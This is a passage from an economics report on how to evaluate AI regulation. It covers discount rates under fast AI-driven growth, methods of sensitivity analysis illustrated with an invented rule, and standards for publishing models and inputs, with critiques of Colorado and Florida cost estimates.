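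Nobody knows whether AI will bring 10% growth, and this uncertainty lowers the discount rate. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 1.5% or 10%, which imply discount rates of 4% and 21%, and a $1 trillion loss occurs in 20 years in either case. The average present value of the loss is $239 billion, equivalent to discounting at 7.4%, well below the 12.5% midpoint of the two rates.

That calculation is right for a loss that is equally likely in both worlds, but many AI harms are more likely in one than the other. If the disaster happens only in the world where AI is powerful enough to produce 10% growth, its expected present value is half of $22 billion, or $11 billion. The analyst therefore has to discount each scenario at its own rate before averaging.

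Growth that varies from year to year has a similar effect. Drupp and colleagues give an extended version of the Ramsey rule for this case:

r = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

Here g is average growth and σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. The last term reflects precautionary saving, the extra saving people do when the future is risky. With an η of 2, this term lowers the discount rate by 0.12 percentage points if σ is 2%, and by 3 points if σ is 10%.

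Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, found that precaution could offset nearly all of the wealth effect. They inferred from technology companies' capital spending that long-run growth would average about 7% a year, with a wide spread of outcomes. The risk-free rate in their model rose by only about half a percentage point, whereas the simple rule would have raised it by about five points, assuming ordinary growth of 2% and the η of 1 that their model implies for saving. The extra return that investors demand on shares rose by about three points.

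Models differ on whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Blockworks, a financial news outlet, describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca. In one, people who expect AI to replace their labour race to invest in it, and interest rates rise. In the other, the risk-free rate falls to near zero although growth rises from 2% to 11%. Because the theory is unsettled, a 21% rate is best treated as the result of one simple formula, and any estimate that depends on it should also be given at an ordinary rate.

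### Losses that grow with the economy

The fall from $456 billion to $22 billion depends on the loss staying at $1 trillion however rich the economy becomes. Some losses do stay fixed, such as the cost of replacing a fixed set of power stations, but losses from fraud, cyberattacks and financial crises tend to grow with the wealth exposed to them.

If a loss is a constant share of output, it grows at the rate g and the discount rate exceeds that growth by only

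r − g = δ + (η − 1)g

A loss that grows in proportion to the economy, and would be $1 trillion today, happens in twenty years. With a δ of 1% and an η of 2, its present value is $615 billion at 1.5% growth and $149 billion at 10%. Faster growth reduces the present value by a factor of about four, compared with about twenty for a loss fixed in dollars. If η is 1, the effect of growth almost cancels out, and the present value is a little over $800 billion at either growth rate. If η is below 1, faster growth increases the present value.

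The wealth effect has almost no influence on the present value of future deaths, because the value of a life rises faster than income when η is above 1. In the version of Jones's model with an η of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is consumption relative to today. After twenty years of 10% growth, c is 6.7 and the money value of a year of life is 52 times what it is now, so a life worth $10 million today would be worth about $517 million. Discounting that at the exact rate of 22.2% gives $9.4 million. At 1.5% growth, the same steps give $8.5 million. In both cases, the present value is roughly the welfare of living, discounted at δ alone.

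An analyst can easily undervalue future lives by taking the discount rate from an AI growth scenario and the value of life from current guidance. A life valued at a fixed $10 million and discounted at 22.2% a year for twenty years is worth only $181,000 today. If the value of life rises in proportion to income, a common convention, the result is $1.2 million, still about an eighth of the figure that consistent assumptions give.

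The dispute over δ, the annual rate at which future welfare is discounted, matters most for catastrophic risks. Welfare in twenty years has 98% of the weight of welfare today with Stern's δ of 0.1%, and 55% with the 3% that Nordhaus used in 2006.

Extinction risk enters the formula a second time. As *The Economics of p(doom)* explains, a constant yearly chance of extinction, m, adds to δ, because benefits in a given year count only if someone is alive to receive them. With a δ of 1% and an m of 1%, a steady stream of welfare is worth 50 times its yearly amount. A rule that cut m to 0.9% would raise that to 52.6 times, a gain of about 5%. An analyst who includes m in the discount rate and also multiplies future benefits by the chance of survival counts the same risk twice.

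### Reporting results at several rates

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) offers a good template for presenting these assumptions. It adds an AI sector to the DICE-2023 climate model and compares two kinds of AI. In the modest case, AI resembles earlier information technology and growth in income per person settles at about 2.1% a year. In the transformative case, it resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100. Without AI, growth would slow to 1.8%.

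They then solved both cases with four sets of δ and η. The main set uses the averages from the survey by Drupp and colleagues, a δ of 1.1% and an η of 1.35. The others come from a survey of philosophers by Nesje, Freeman and colleagues, the Stern Review, and Nordhaus's 2016 model, which used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 1.45. The results below are the best 2025 carbon price per ton of carbon dioxide and the economic gain from AI, expressed as a permanent rise in consumption.

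| Source of δ and η | Carbon price, modest AI | Carbon price, transformative AI | Gain from modest AI | Gain from transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | $53 | $36 | 7.1% | 86% |
| Philosophers | $55 | $37 | 8.1% | 93% |
| Stern | $118 | $76 | 47% | 918% |
| Nordhaus | $40 | $29 | 3.7% | 49% |

The carbon price for 2025 is lower with transformative AI in every row, even though transformative AI causes more warming. The wealth effect is probably the main reason. With the economists' inputs, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 3.9% at 2.1% growth and 6.6% at 4.1% growth. AI also reduces climate damage in this model by helping people adapt. Later in the century, emissions from the larger economy outweigh both effects, and the carbon price becomes higher with transformative AI. By 2100 the best price with the economists' inputs is $557 for transformative AI and $291 for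 modest AI.

Because Ye and colleagues report every combination, a reader who rejects their main choice can look up another. The results also show which disputes matter. Economists' and philosophers' inputs give almost the same carbon prices, while moving from Nordhaus's inputs to Stern's roughly triples them. Replacing the damage function can have an even larger effect. Two alternatives gave carbon prices of $29 and $599 in the modest case, compared with the main estimate of $53.

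The model counts no harm from AI except through the climate, so its gains don't measure AI's overall value. They do show, contrary to a common impression, that a low discount rate need not favour strict regulation. Moving from Nordhaus's inputs to Stern's multiplies the value of the growth from AI by 13 in the modest case and by 19 in the transformative one, far more than it raises the carbon price. An analyst who adopts Stern's rate to give weight to a distant disaster must also apply it to the growth lost to regulation, which may make a rule that permanently slows growth look worse.

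## Testing how far the answer depends on the inputs

Readers can learn little from a single estimate of a rule's net benefit unless they know how much it would change with different inputs. Analysts can test this in several ways, each with its own weaknesses. The methods are easiest to compare on one rule simple enough to work out by hand.

### An invented rule

Every number in this example is invented. An economy produces $30 trillion a year, and AI adds 1.5% of GDP, or $450 billion. A rule reduces that gain by 10%, or $45 billion a year, and costs firms another $2 billion a year in compliance. Without the rule, there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that destroys a year's GDP, an expected loss of $30 billion a year. The rule cuts that risk by a fifth, which is worth $6 billion a year.

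Net benefit = (GDP × yearly risk × share of risk removed) − (GDP × AI's gain × share forfeited) − compliance cost

The result is 6 − 45 − 2, or −$41 billion a year. Costs and benefits are the same every year, so the discount rate can't change the sign.

The table below varies one input at a time and holds the other four at their central values. The range for AI's gain runs from roughly Acemoglu's estimate to Goldman Sachs's. The range for the share forfeited goes up to 100%, the share that CCIA's calculation for state AI laws implies. The other ranges are guesses.

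| Input | Central value | Range | Net benefit at low end | Net benefit at high end | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's gain | 1.5% of GDP | 0.7% to 7% | −$17 billion | −$206 billion | 0.13% |
| Share of gain forfeited | 10% | 1% to 100% | −$0.5 billion | −$446 billion | 0.89% |
| Compliance cost | $2 billion | $0.2 billion to $20 billion | −$39 billion | −$59 billion | none |
| Yearly risk | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | −$46 billion | +$13 billion | 0.78% |
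| Share of risk removed | 20% | 2% to 50% | −$46 billion | −$32 billion | none |

Analysts can measure compliance cost better than any other input, but here it doesn't change the sign of the result. If it were ten times higher, the net loss would grow from $41 billion to $59 billion, and if it were zero, the loss would still be $39 billion. The yearly risk and the share of AI's gain forfeited come closest to deciding the sign, and they are the inputs analysts know least about. A survey of compliance hours would therefore improve the estimate but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to adopt the rule.

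### One input at a time

The most common kind of sensitivity test changes one input and holds the others fixed. Analysts often draw the results as a tornado chart, a stack of bars with the widest at the top. The method is popular partly because it is easy to interpret. If only the assumed risk has changed, any change in the result must come from it.

The method works well for inputs whose effects add up. Raising the risk to 1% improves the invented rule's result by $54 billion, and cutting the share forfeited to 1% improves it by $40.5 billion. Doing both improves it by the sum, $94.5 billion, and turns the loss into a gain of $53.5 billion.

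Adding up the effects of changing each input separately gives the wrong answer when the inputs multiply each other. On its own, raising the share of risk removed from 20% to 50% adds $9 billion, and making the risk ten times as large adds $54 billion. Adding both gains to the original estimate gives a net benefit of $22 billion. Changing both inputs together gives $103 billion, because the rule now removes half of the larger risk. Statisticians call the $81 billion difference an interaction.

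Changing one input at a time also misses the most extreme results. In the table, the results run from −$446 billion to +$13 billion. When all five inputs vary within their ranges at the same time, the results run from −$2.1 trillion to +$148 billion.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to explain the problem with changing one input at a time. Each combination of three inputs is a point in a cube, with the central estimate in the middle. Changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half the cube. The equivalent ball fills 16% of the space with five inputs and 0.25% with ten.

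The corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, are more likely for AI rules than they would be if the inputs were unrelated, because the same powerful AI would bring both high growth and high risk. Calling the corners unlikely is therefore a poor defense of the method.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that at least a fifth had clearly tested sensitivity by changing one input at a time in models where that method doesn't work. The share rises to 65% if it includes papers that left the method or the type of model unclear. Of the 18 papers in economics and finance, eight changed one input at a time and five changed inputs together. Changing inputs together also usually exposes mistakes in the model.

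### Break-even values

The invented rule breaks even if the risk of disaster is about 0.78% a year, which is its $47 billion of costs divided by the $6,000 billion it would be worth if disaster were certain. Readers who doubt the analyst's 0.1% can still use this figure, because they only have to judge whether the true risk is above or below it.

That judgement is easier to make over a period people can picture. A yearly risk of 0.78% adds up to about 15% over twenty years, whereas 0.1% adds up to about 2%. Forecasters usually give probabilities for a decade or a century, which can't be compared directly with a yearly break-even value.

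Break-even values can also show that a rule would fail at its assumed cost however effective it was. At a risk of 0.1%, the rule would have to remove 157% of the risk to break even, which is impossible. Its supporters therefore have to argue that the risk is higher or that the rule forfeits less growth.

A break-even value still depends on the other inputs. The rule's break-even risk is 0.11% a year if the rule forfeits 1% of AI's gain, and 7.5% if it forfeits the entire gain. An analyst who publishes only the 0.78% figure replaces one uncertain number with another that looks more certain.

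### Monte Carlo simulation and Sobol indices

Jones's 10 million runs with randomly drawn inputs were a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, the analyst must choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input and gets a spread of results instead of a single number.

For the invented rule, suppose that only the risk and the share forfeited are uncertain, and that each tenfold step in their ranges is equally likely, so that a risk between 0.01% and 0.1% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. The rule then has a 14% chance of a net benefit, and its average result is −$86 billion. If instead every value in the same ranges is equally likely, the chance falls to 5% and the average to −$199 billion. No evidence favours either distribution.

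Simulation results also depend on whether the inputs are assumed to move together. Suppose the risk is either 0.1% or 1%, the rule removes either 10% or 30% of it, and the two values of each are equally likely. If the risk and the rule's effectiveness are unrelated, the expected benefit is $33 billion a year. If the rule works worst when the risk is high, perhaps because very capable AI is harder to control, the expected benefit is $19.5 billion. If it works best when the risk is high, the expected benefit is $46.5 billion.

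Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the results spread, from sensitivity analysis, which finds the inputs responsible. Economists often use the second name for the first activity. A simulation alone does only the first. To do the second, an analyst can calculate variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

First-order index of an input = variance of the average result as that input changes ÷ total variance of the result

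The index is the share of the variance, a standard measure of spread, that would disappear on average if the input's true value were known. An index of 1 means that the input accounts for all of the spread.

When inputs interact, the indices sum to less than 1. For the benefit of the invented rule alone, if each tenfold step in the risk is equally likely, and so is any share of risk removed from 2% to 50%, the risk accounts for 67% of the variance and the share removed for 14%. The remaining 19% comes from the interaction between the two, which one-at-a-time tests would not detect.

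These indices rank inputs by their effect on the size of the result, not on its sign, which seriously limits their use for judging a rule. In the simulation of the whole rule, the share forfeited accounts for 98% of the variance and the risk for only 2%. Analysts often use the indices to find inputs they can safely fix at one value, but fixing the risk at 0.1% would reduce the chance of a net benefit from 14% to zero, because at that risk the rule has no net benefit even at the lowest share forfeited in the range.

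An analyst who wants to know whether a rule produces a gain or a loss can instead use Monte Carlo filtering, which sorts the simulated results into gains and losses and compares the inputs in each group. For the invented rule, every gain occurs with a risk above 0.1% and a forfeited share below 13%. These thresholds are more useful for a decision than either the 14% or the 98%.

### Whether invented distributions hide the invention

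Critics of these simulations object that the distributions are as made up as the inputs they cover. A probability of 14% looks like a finding, but it comes from two ranges and a distribution shape that the analyst chose. Readers can easily question a single assumed value, but few will question the shape of a distribution in an appendix.

The economist Edward Leamer has made a version of this objection for decades. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), he argued that forming a distribution from scratch involves countless partly arbitrary decisions, and that the public is right to resist the results. In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, written for the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, he calls it impossible to commit to any one such distribution.

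Analysts may also narrow the input ranges until the answer looks acceptable. Saltelli and colleagues note that ranges that reflect the real uncertainty can give results from large losses to large gains, which the client may not want to hear. They recommend checking whether analysts have shrunk or inflated the uncertainty in their inputs.

The objection applies to the headline probability. An analyst shouldn't report that the invented rule has "a 14% chance" of a net benefit when an equally defensible distribution gives 5%. But this isn't a reason to go back to one value for each input, because a single value is also a distribution, with all the probability on one point. That is the most extreme choice available, and it hides the other combinations a simulation would show.

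An analyst can survey experts, publish their answers and combine them into a distribution by a stated method. Other researchers can repeat and dispute this work, which makes it better evidence than a range chosen to look cautious, though the experts can all be wrong in the same direction.

Leamer's answer was to report how the conclusions change as the assumptions change, which he summed up as "The mapping is the message." For the invented rule, the mapping under both distributions is that gains occur only when the risk is above 0.1% and the rule forfeits less than 13% of AI's gain.

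### Extreme bounds

In Leamer's extreme bounds analysis, the analyst decides which assumptions are open to doubt, tries every combination of them without using probabilities, and reports the highest and lowest results. If the two have different signs, the conclusion is fragile.

Leamer's example was whether the death penalty deters murder. An ordinary statistical estimate from 1950 data on 44 American states suggested that each execution prevented about 13 murders. Leamer then imagined five researchers with different views of what causes murder and let each leave out the variables they thought doubtful. For one who believed mainly in punishment, the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 22.6 murders prevented per execution. For one who blamed poverty, they ranged from 25.6 murders prevented to 12.4 caused. Leamer concluded that the data were too weak to support any inference about deterrence.

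For the invented rule, varying the two least-known inputs gives bounds of −$451 billion and +$53.5 billion, so the sign of the estimate is in doubt. The bounds don't show whether the upper one is realistic or depends on an unlikely combination of inputs.

*The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, a Federal Reserve paper by Ericsson, shows that a robust result can be wrong and a fragile one right. In one example, the true effect is 1 and the full model estimates it precisely, but the bounds on the estimate run from −0.5 to 1 because some of the models tested leave out an important variable. If every model leaves out the same important variable, they can all give the same wrong answer. Similarly, if every estimate of an AI rule's effects assumes that the rule doesn't change the direction of research, their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

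McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, add that the method is also arbitrary, in a way similar to the selective reporting it was meant to replace, because somebody still has to choose which assumptions are doubtful. Statisticians have partly fixed the problem of implausible bounds by discarding combinations that fit the data badly. They can't do this for an AI rule's yearly risk or forfeited growth, because there are no data to fit. The ends of the ranges therefore determine the bounds completely and need a justification.

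### Choosing without probabilities

An official who has seen the bounds still has to decide whether to adopt the rule. Decision theorists have proposed criteria for such choices that don't require probabilities, and the economist Charles Manski discusses two of them in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026). Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which Manski considers extremely conservative. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option would have done.

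DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied minimax regret to the dispute over discount rates. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, into 42 possible descriptions of the world. They compared 43 policies: the ideal policy for each description, plus doing nothing. For each policy, they found the description in which it fell furthest short of the ideal. The policy whose largest shortfall was smallest corresponded to a discount rate of about 2%, and it kept warming below 2°C for most of the weights they gave to costs and damages.

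The result matches the median answer in Drupp and colleagues' survey, even though it doesn't come from polling anyone about the rate. The explanation is probably partly mechanical, since future losses have larger present values at low discount rates, so mistakes in those cases produce the largest regrets. The criterion also leaves out any possibility that isn't on the list. DeCanio and colleagues used one climate damage function and one abatement cost function at a time, and Manski acknowledges that the shapes of both are uncertain.

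The minimax regret choice for the invented rule depends on the ranges assumed for the inputs. The largest regret from rejecting the rule is $53.5 billion a year, which occurs if the risk is 1% and the rule would have forfeited only 1% of AI's gain. If the rule could forfeit all of the gain, the largest regret from adopting it is $451 billion, so the official should reject it. If it could forfeit at most 10%, the largest regret from adopting it is $46 billion, so the official should adopt it, even though the central estimate is a loss of $41 billion. The choice switches from adopting to rejecting when the upper limit passes about 12%.

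Without probabilities, people therefore argue about the limits of the ranges instead. This helps when they can agree on what is possible but not on how likely it is, though with AI rules they often disagree about both.

### Whether inputs or model structure matter more

All of these methods vary the numbers in the model's formula but not the formula itself, which may also be wrong. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compared these two sources of uncertainty by running six climate-economy models, including DICE, with the same distributions for three inputs: population growth, growth in output per person, and how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles.

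Some models were too slow to run thousands of times, so each team ran its model on a grid of 125 combinations, using five values for each of the three inputs. The researchers fitted a simple formula to the results and checked that it reproduced them closely. They then used the formula instead of the model to calculate results for a million random combinations of inputs. An analyst with a large model such as REMI could do the same.

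The researchers based the distribution for economic growth on a survey. They approached 25 specialists, and 13 gave complete answers. The combined forecast had a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year, which compounds into large differences by 2100. This input accounted for most of the spread in nearly every result, though the researchers describe it as the least carefully studied of the three. They also tested what would happen if the inputs moved together, and even a perfect correlation between population and productivity growth changed the spread of temperatures by only 9%.

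For warming in 2100, the inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. The standard deviation was 0.95°C across all the results but 0.26°C across the six models' averages. Judging the uncertainty by comparing the models' central forecasts would have understated it almost fourfold.

For the social cost of carbon, the choice of model mattered more than the inputs. Differences between models were 80% as large as the total spread, compared with 26% for warming. Only three of the six models could calculate this cost, and their median values for 2020 were about $2, $15 and $18 a ton. The $2 estimate came from a model with a different damage function. Gillingham and colleagues didn't include damages among their three uncertain inputs because half of the models didn't represent them, so their conclusion that inputs matter more than model structure doesn't extend to the value of harm.

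Climate models share much of their physics, and Gillingham and colleagues suspect that modellers had revised their baselines to agree after years of comparing them. Models of AI rules have no such common core. Some treat a rule as a cost and others as a loss of productivity, and most include no harm from AI. Varying the inputs of one such model will therefore miss much of the uncertainty, and so will comparing the central estimates of several.

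The invented rule illustrates how much the structure can matter. Suppose that instead of permanently forfeiting 10% of AI's gain, the rule delays the gain's gradual ten-year rise to 1.5% of GDP by one year. The net result is the same −$41 billion in each of the first ten years, so output data from those years could not show which version was correct. From the eleventh year, however, the delayed version yields $4 billion a year. At a 2% discount rate, the rule's present value is about −$200 billion if it causes a delay and about −$2 trillion if the loss is permanent.

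### A minimum standard

An estimate of what an AI rule costs or saves should come with at least a table of results over the plausible range of each decisive input, the break-even values of those inputs, and the result from one or more other model structures. An input is decisive if its plausible range reaches or comes close to its break-even value.

For the invented rule, the first two fit in one small table:

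| Share of AI's gain forfeited | Risk 0.01% a year | Risk 0.1% a year | Risk 1% a year | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$5.9 billion | −$0.5 billion | +$53.5 billion | 0.11% |
| 10% | −$46.4 billion | −$41 billion | +$13 billion | 0.78% |
| 100% | −$451.4 billion | −$446 billion | −$392 billion | 7.5% |

The table covers more than two inputs because some of them are multiplied together. AI's gain is multiplied by the share forfeited, so forfeiting 10% of a 15% gain costs the same as forfeiting all of a 1.5% gain. Likewise, removing 50% of a 0.4% risk is worth the same as removing 20% of a 1% risk. Readers with a different growth forecast or a different view of the rule's effectiveness can therefore still find the cell closest to their assumptions.

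Nobody has shown that the nine cells are equally likely, so two positive cells don't mean there is a two-in-nine chance that the rule's benefits will exceed its costs. An analyst who adds a simulation should run it with at least two distributions for the inputs and report each result.

The analyst should also justify the limits of each input's range. Published estimates or an expert survey can supply them for some inputs. For the rest, the range should extend to the logical limits, since a rule can't forfeit more than all of AI's gain or remove more than all of the risk. Ranges this wide will often leave it unclear whether the rule's net benefit is positive or negative, and the analyst should then report that instead of a central figure.

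## Publishing the model and its inputs

A sensitivity table shows results only for the values its author chose to try. Anyone who wants to try other values, or to look for a mistake, has to rerun the estimate. A stranger can do that, and judge the result, only if the analyst publishes:

- the model, as computer code or as equations complete enough to rebuild it, with its version number
- the data, or exact directions for getting them
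- a table of every input, with its value, the range tested, its source and its kind (measured, borrowed, elicited or assumed)
- the funder, and any stake the analyst has in the result
- earlier versions of the estimate, with a note of what changed

Naming the funder helps readers decide what to check first, though they don't need the name to rerun the model. The cost inputs deserve the closest look if firms that the rule would burden paid for the estimate, and the benefit inputs do if the agency proposing the rule paid. One sentence is enough, as in Verschuere and Cameron's disclosure of their employer's stake.

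### What the National Academies asked for in 2017

The most detailed official standard of this kind is for the social cost of carbon. The US agencies that set the figure asked the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, how to improve it. The resulting report, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), recommended splitting the calculation into four modules: population, GDP and emissions; climate; damages; and discounting. Specialists could then review or replace one module without rebuilding the others. The report acknowledged that modellers who work this way may neglect feedback between modules.

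The committee also asked the agencies to make their code available for other researchers to review, use and modify, and to identify the uncertainties they had not quantified. It asked them to state openly how far each feature of the model was "evidence-based or judgment-based". The last column in an input table is for this information. The committee recommended an update about every five years, with peer review, public comment and regular checks by an independent panel.

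EPA followed most of this advice. Its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) has a table listing each of the committee's near-term recommendations and what the agency did about it. Cropper, an outside reviewer, agreed in EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023) that the agency had met all the near-term recommendations and some of the longer-term ones. The unfinished items include damage from crossing critical thresholds, the kind of harm Weitzman's steep curve was meant to represent.

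The five-year cycle never became routine. The group of agencies responsible for it was still working on an update when EPA published its own, and President Trump disbanded the group in January 2025. EPA had put links to its report (EPA 2023), the code, the public comments, its responses and the peer review on a single web page. That page survives in a snapshot of the agency's website from the day before the administration changed. Analysts should therefore also deposit their files somewhere their organisation doesn't control.

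EPA's code is a good guide to what rerunning a model requires. The instructions in its public folder, *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, use only free software. For one gas and one year of emissions, the three sets of damage estimates take about one minute, three hours and seven hours to run. Running them for all three gases and seven years takes at least 235 hours of processor time, or about ten days on a single processor. The folder also holds the finished results, so a reader can look up a number without running the code. EPA specifies an older version of the programming language because newer versions generate random numbers differently, which could change the results slightly.

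Old versions of a model help show why an estimate changed. New York State's environmental agency reran the earlier federal calculation with a constant discount rate of 2% instead of 3%, and the social cost of carbon rose from $51 to $121 a tonne. The new models, data and method of discounting account for the remaining rise to $190. By this measure, the lower rate multiplied the figure by 2.4 and the other changes multiplied it by 1.6. EPA cautions that a complete breakdown is difficult because some of the changes interact.

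EPA also published a table of uncertain inputs, which is the closest official precedent for the table recommended here. It lists each part of the model, the uncertainty the agency included and the evidence behind it. For example, forecasts of economic growth combine records from 113 countries over 118 years with expert judgement, which gets more weight in later years. However, the table doesn't classify inputs by kind, and readers have to consult the appendix of another paper for the values of many climate parameters.

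### An input table for the Colorado estimate

The table below covers the Common Sense Institute's report on Colorado's 2024 AI law. The institute published nearly all of this information, but spread it over several sections.

| Input | Value used | Other values tested | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in production costs in six sectors | 1% | None | The institute's choice | Assumed |
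| Loss of productivity | 1% | None | The Florida study's assumption | Assumed |
| Cut in the technology sector's contribution to growth | 40% | None | Fall in money raised per venture deal in the EU, applied to a whole sector | Assumed |
| Cut in the growth of AI-related jobs | 5% | 10% and 15% | The institute's choice | Assumed |
| Cut in the growth of venture capital | 17% | 39.6% | Study of the EU's data-protection law | Borrowed |
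| Venture capital per $1 million of GDP | $10,426 | None | The institute's estimate | Probably measured |
| Growth in Colorado's GDP in 2026 | $28 billion | None | REMI's forecast | Borrowed |
| Yearly spending on human resources per employee | $2,810 | None | The research firm Gartner | Borrowed |
| Technology's share of that spending | 8.4% | None | Gartner | Borrowed |
| Rise in that technology spending | 10% | 5%, not run through REMI | Study of tasks that language models could affect | Assumed |
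| Number of workers | About 4.2 million | None | Inferred from the four human-resources figures | Unclear |
| Value of the harm the law prevents | Zero | None | Left out | Assumed |

The two largest estimated job losses both come from an assumed shock, while the two venture-capital scenarios, which use a borrowed shock, give far smaller losses. A reader who sees this table next to the results can tell that the size of the headline number comes from the institute's choices.

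The number of workers is in the table only because the report's text doesn't state it. The institute calculated that firms would spend $99.4 million more on human-resources technology. Dividing that by 10% of 8.4% of $2,810 gives 4.2 million workers, well above the roughly 3 million people on Colorado payrolls. The institute may have counted self-employed people, who have no human-resources department, or it may have used a different method, since its methodology note describes the calculation as a share of wages. A line in the report giving the number of workers and the method would have settled the question.

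A table also forces the author to define each input once. The institute describes the 17% as a fall in four different quantities: monthly deals, the weekly amount of deals, the weekly volume of deals and weekly funding.

The last row is there because leaving out the discrimination that the law was meant to prevent amounts to valuing it at zero.

### Closed and open models

REMI, the model behind the Colorado estimate, is a commercial product. Only paying clients can use it, and its source code isn't freely available. CWEMF's *REMI (Regional Economic Models, Inc)*, an entry in an inventory of models made for a California state agency, lists the model's price at $10,000 or more. Critics can still learn a lot about it from REMI's *Model Documentation* pages, which give equations, data sources and estimation procedures. The model's clients also include hundreds of government agencies and universities,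 any of which could repeat a run.

Published equations cannot fully replace code. A researcher quoted by Shipman (2013), in *New energy model offers transparency to let others replicate findings*, pointed out that without the code nobody can tell whether the software does what the equations describe. The price also excludes many of the people most likely to object, such as small consumer groups and journalists.

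Other models are much easier to access. PSLmodels' *OG-USA*, the model used for the Florida estimate, has a public-domain licence, so anyone may run or change it. Tan, Rennels and Parthum (2024) describe the three models behind the earlier federal carbon values, including DICE, as open-source. *GATE* has a public sandbox where users can change settings and see the effect on growth, and the paper gives plausible ranges and reasons for the default values. Users can test only the inputs the sandbox exposes, and they need the code to replace an equation. The *GATE* paper notes that varying the model's parameters can't fully address the limits of its structure.

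The Florida estimate is the clearest case of an open model with an unsupported input. Anyone can download OG-USA and enter the 1% loss of efficiency, but running the model can't show that AI rules would cause that loss. The brief also doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the estimate, because Longe doesn't give the size of the assumed fall in workers' productivity. An endnote refers readers to a Substack post by Richard Evans for details of the model.

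Bistline (2020) argues that open data, equations and documentation are not enough, because models also contain assumptions that reflect their makers' values. Examples include the choice of discount rate and the decision to count a cost to firms but not a harm to job applicants.

The input table would improve the published estimates of AI rules more than any other item on the list. The job losses that REMI calculates seem to rise in proportion to the shock, so a reader can predict the effect of half the shock without the code. Code matters more for a model such as *GATE*, in which the economy behaves very differently once AI passes a threshold.

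### Checking the summary against the body

Most readers see only the summary, so a mistake there misleads more people than one in an appendix. In the technology-sector scenario, the body of the Common Sense Institute's report puts lost personal income at $4.1 billion, but the key findings put it at $8.9 billion, which is actually the loss of business sales.

A reader who knew the terms could have caught the error without reading the body. Business sales include every sale along a supply chain, so they normally exceed GDP. Personal income is mostly paid out of GDP, and the same list gives a GDP loss of only $5.5 billion.

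This scenario's figure for the loss of disposable income (personal income after tax) also looks wrong. It is $2.1 billion, or 51% of the $4.1 billion loss of personal income. In the institute's other scenarios that report both, the ratio is about 86%. At that ratio the loss of disposable income would be about $3.5 billion, so this mistake, if it is one, understates the harm. The summary and the body give the same figure, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

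The best protection is to generate the summary figures and the tables from the same file, so that nobody retypes a number or its label. EPA does something similar with a published script that averages the results of the three damage models and produces the final table. Where authors copy figures by hand, a colleague who didn't write the summary should trace each one back to the body and check its value, label and year. For example, the institute's summary gives the GDP loss from human-resources compliance as $171 million, while the body gives it as $79.2 million. Both can be right, since one figure is for 2030 and the other for 2026.

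### A wording rule for summaries and press releases

Authors should identify an assumption as such in the same sentence as the result that depends on it. The Common Sense Institute mentioned the 1% cost increase in its key findings, but wrote that the modelling results "show" what the bill "would cause". The finding could instead read: "If the law raised production costs in six sectors by 1%, which is our assumption, Colorado would have about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030." This wording is slightly longer, but a newspaper could still quote it.

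The condition has to be in the same sentence as the estimate because people quote single sentences, and the US Chamber of Commerce has already presented an assumed 1% as a projection. Wording can also become more certain within one document. Longe begins with what the model "suggests" and what Florida "could lose", and concludes that "the quantitative evidence demonstrates" the damage, but adds no evidence for the 1% between the two passages.

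The other kinds of input need their own wording. An author can write that researchers measured a quantity, that a figure comes from Europe's experience with a privacy law, or that the median expert in a survey gave a certain answer. "Projects" is a fair verb when the analyst has evidence for both the shock and the model's response to it.

Supporters of regulation should follow the same rule. The British estimate of £100 million in prevented discrimination would then read, "If AI causes 1% of workplace discrimination, and regulation prevents a tenth of that, the benefit is about £100 million." Readers can see from this wording that both figures are guesses.

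### Trade secrets and cost

Analysts can't publish REMI's code, because it belongs to the company that sells it. But the institute chose the 1% itself, and nothing about that figure is secret. A client who can't share a model can still publish how it responds to a range of shocks. Runs with production costs 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% higher would have let readers look up the job loss for whichever increase they found believable. Gillingham and colleagues did a more elaborate version of this for slow climate models.

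Confidential business data are a harder problem, because firms may refuse to reveal their compliance costs if rivals can see them. The analyst can publish the questions, the number of firms that answered, and the median and range of the answers, and let an independent reviewer see the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Even a range may reveal too much when a rule covers only a few companies, as the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule did. If a confidential input could change the sign of the net benefit and no outsider has checked it, officials should give the estimate little weight.

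Cost is a stronger objection to publishing full replication files than to publishing an input table. A think tank writing a short brief can't match EPA, which had its own economists and could draw on the work of several research groups. It is reasonable to expect more from an estimate that a government uses to justify or reject a rule than from a blog post. But the Colorado table has only twelve rows, and running the model required almost all of that information anyway. The Florida brief had even less to document, because other people had already built OG-USA and published its documentation.

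## Having critics test the estimate

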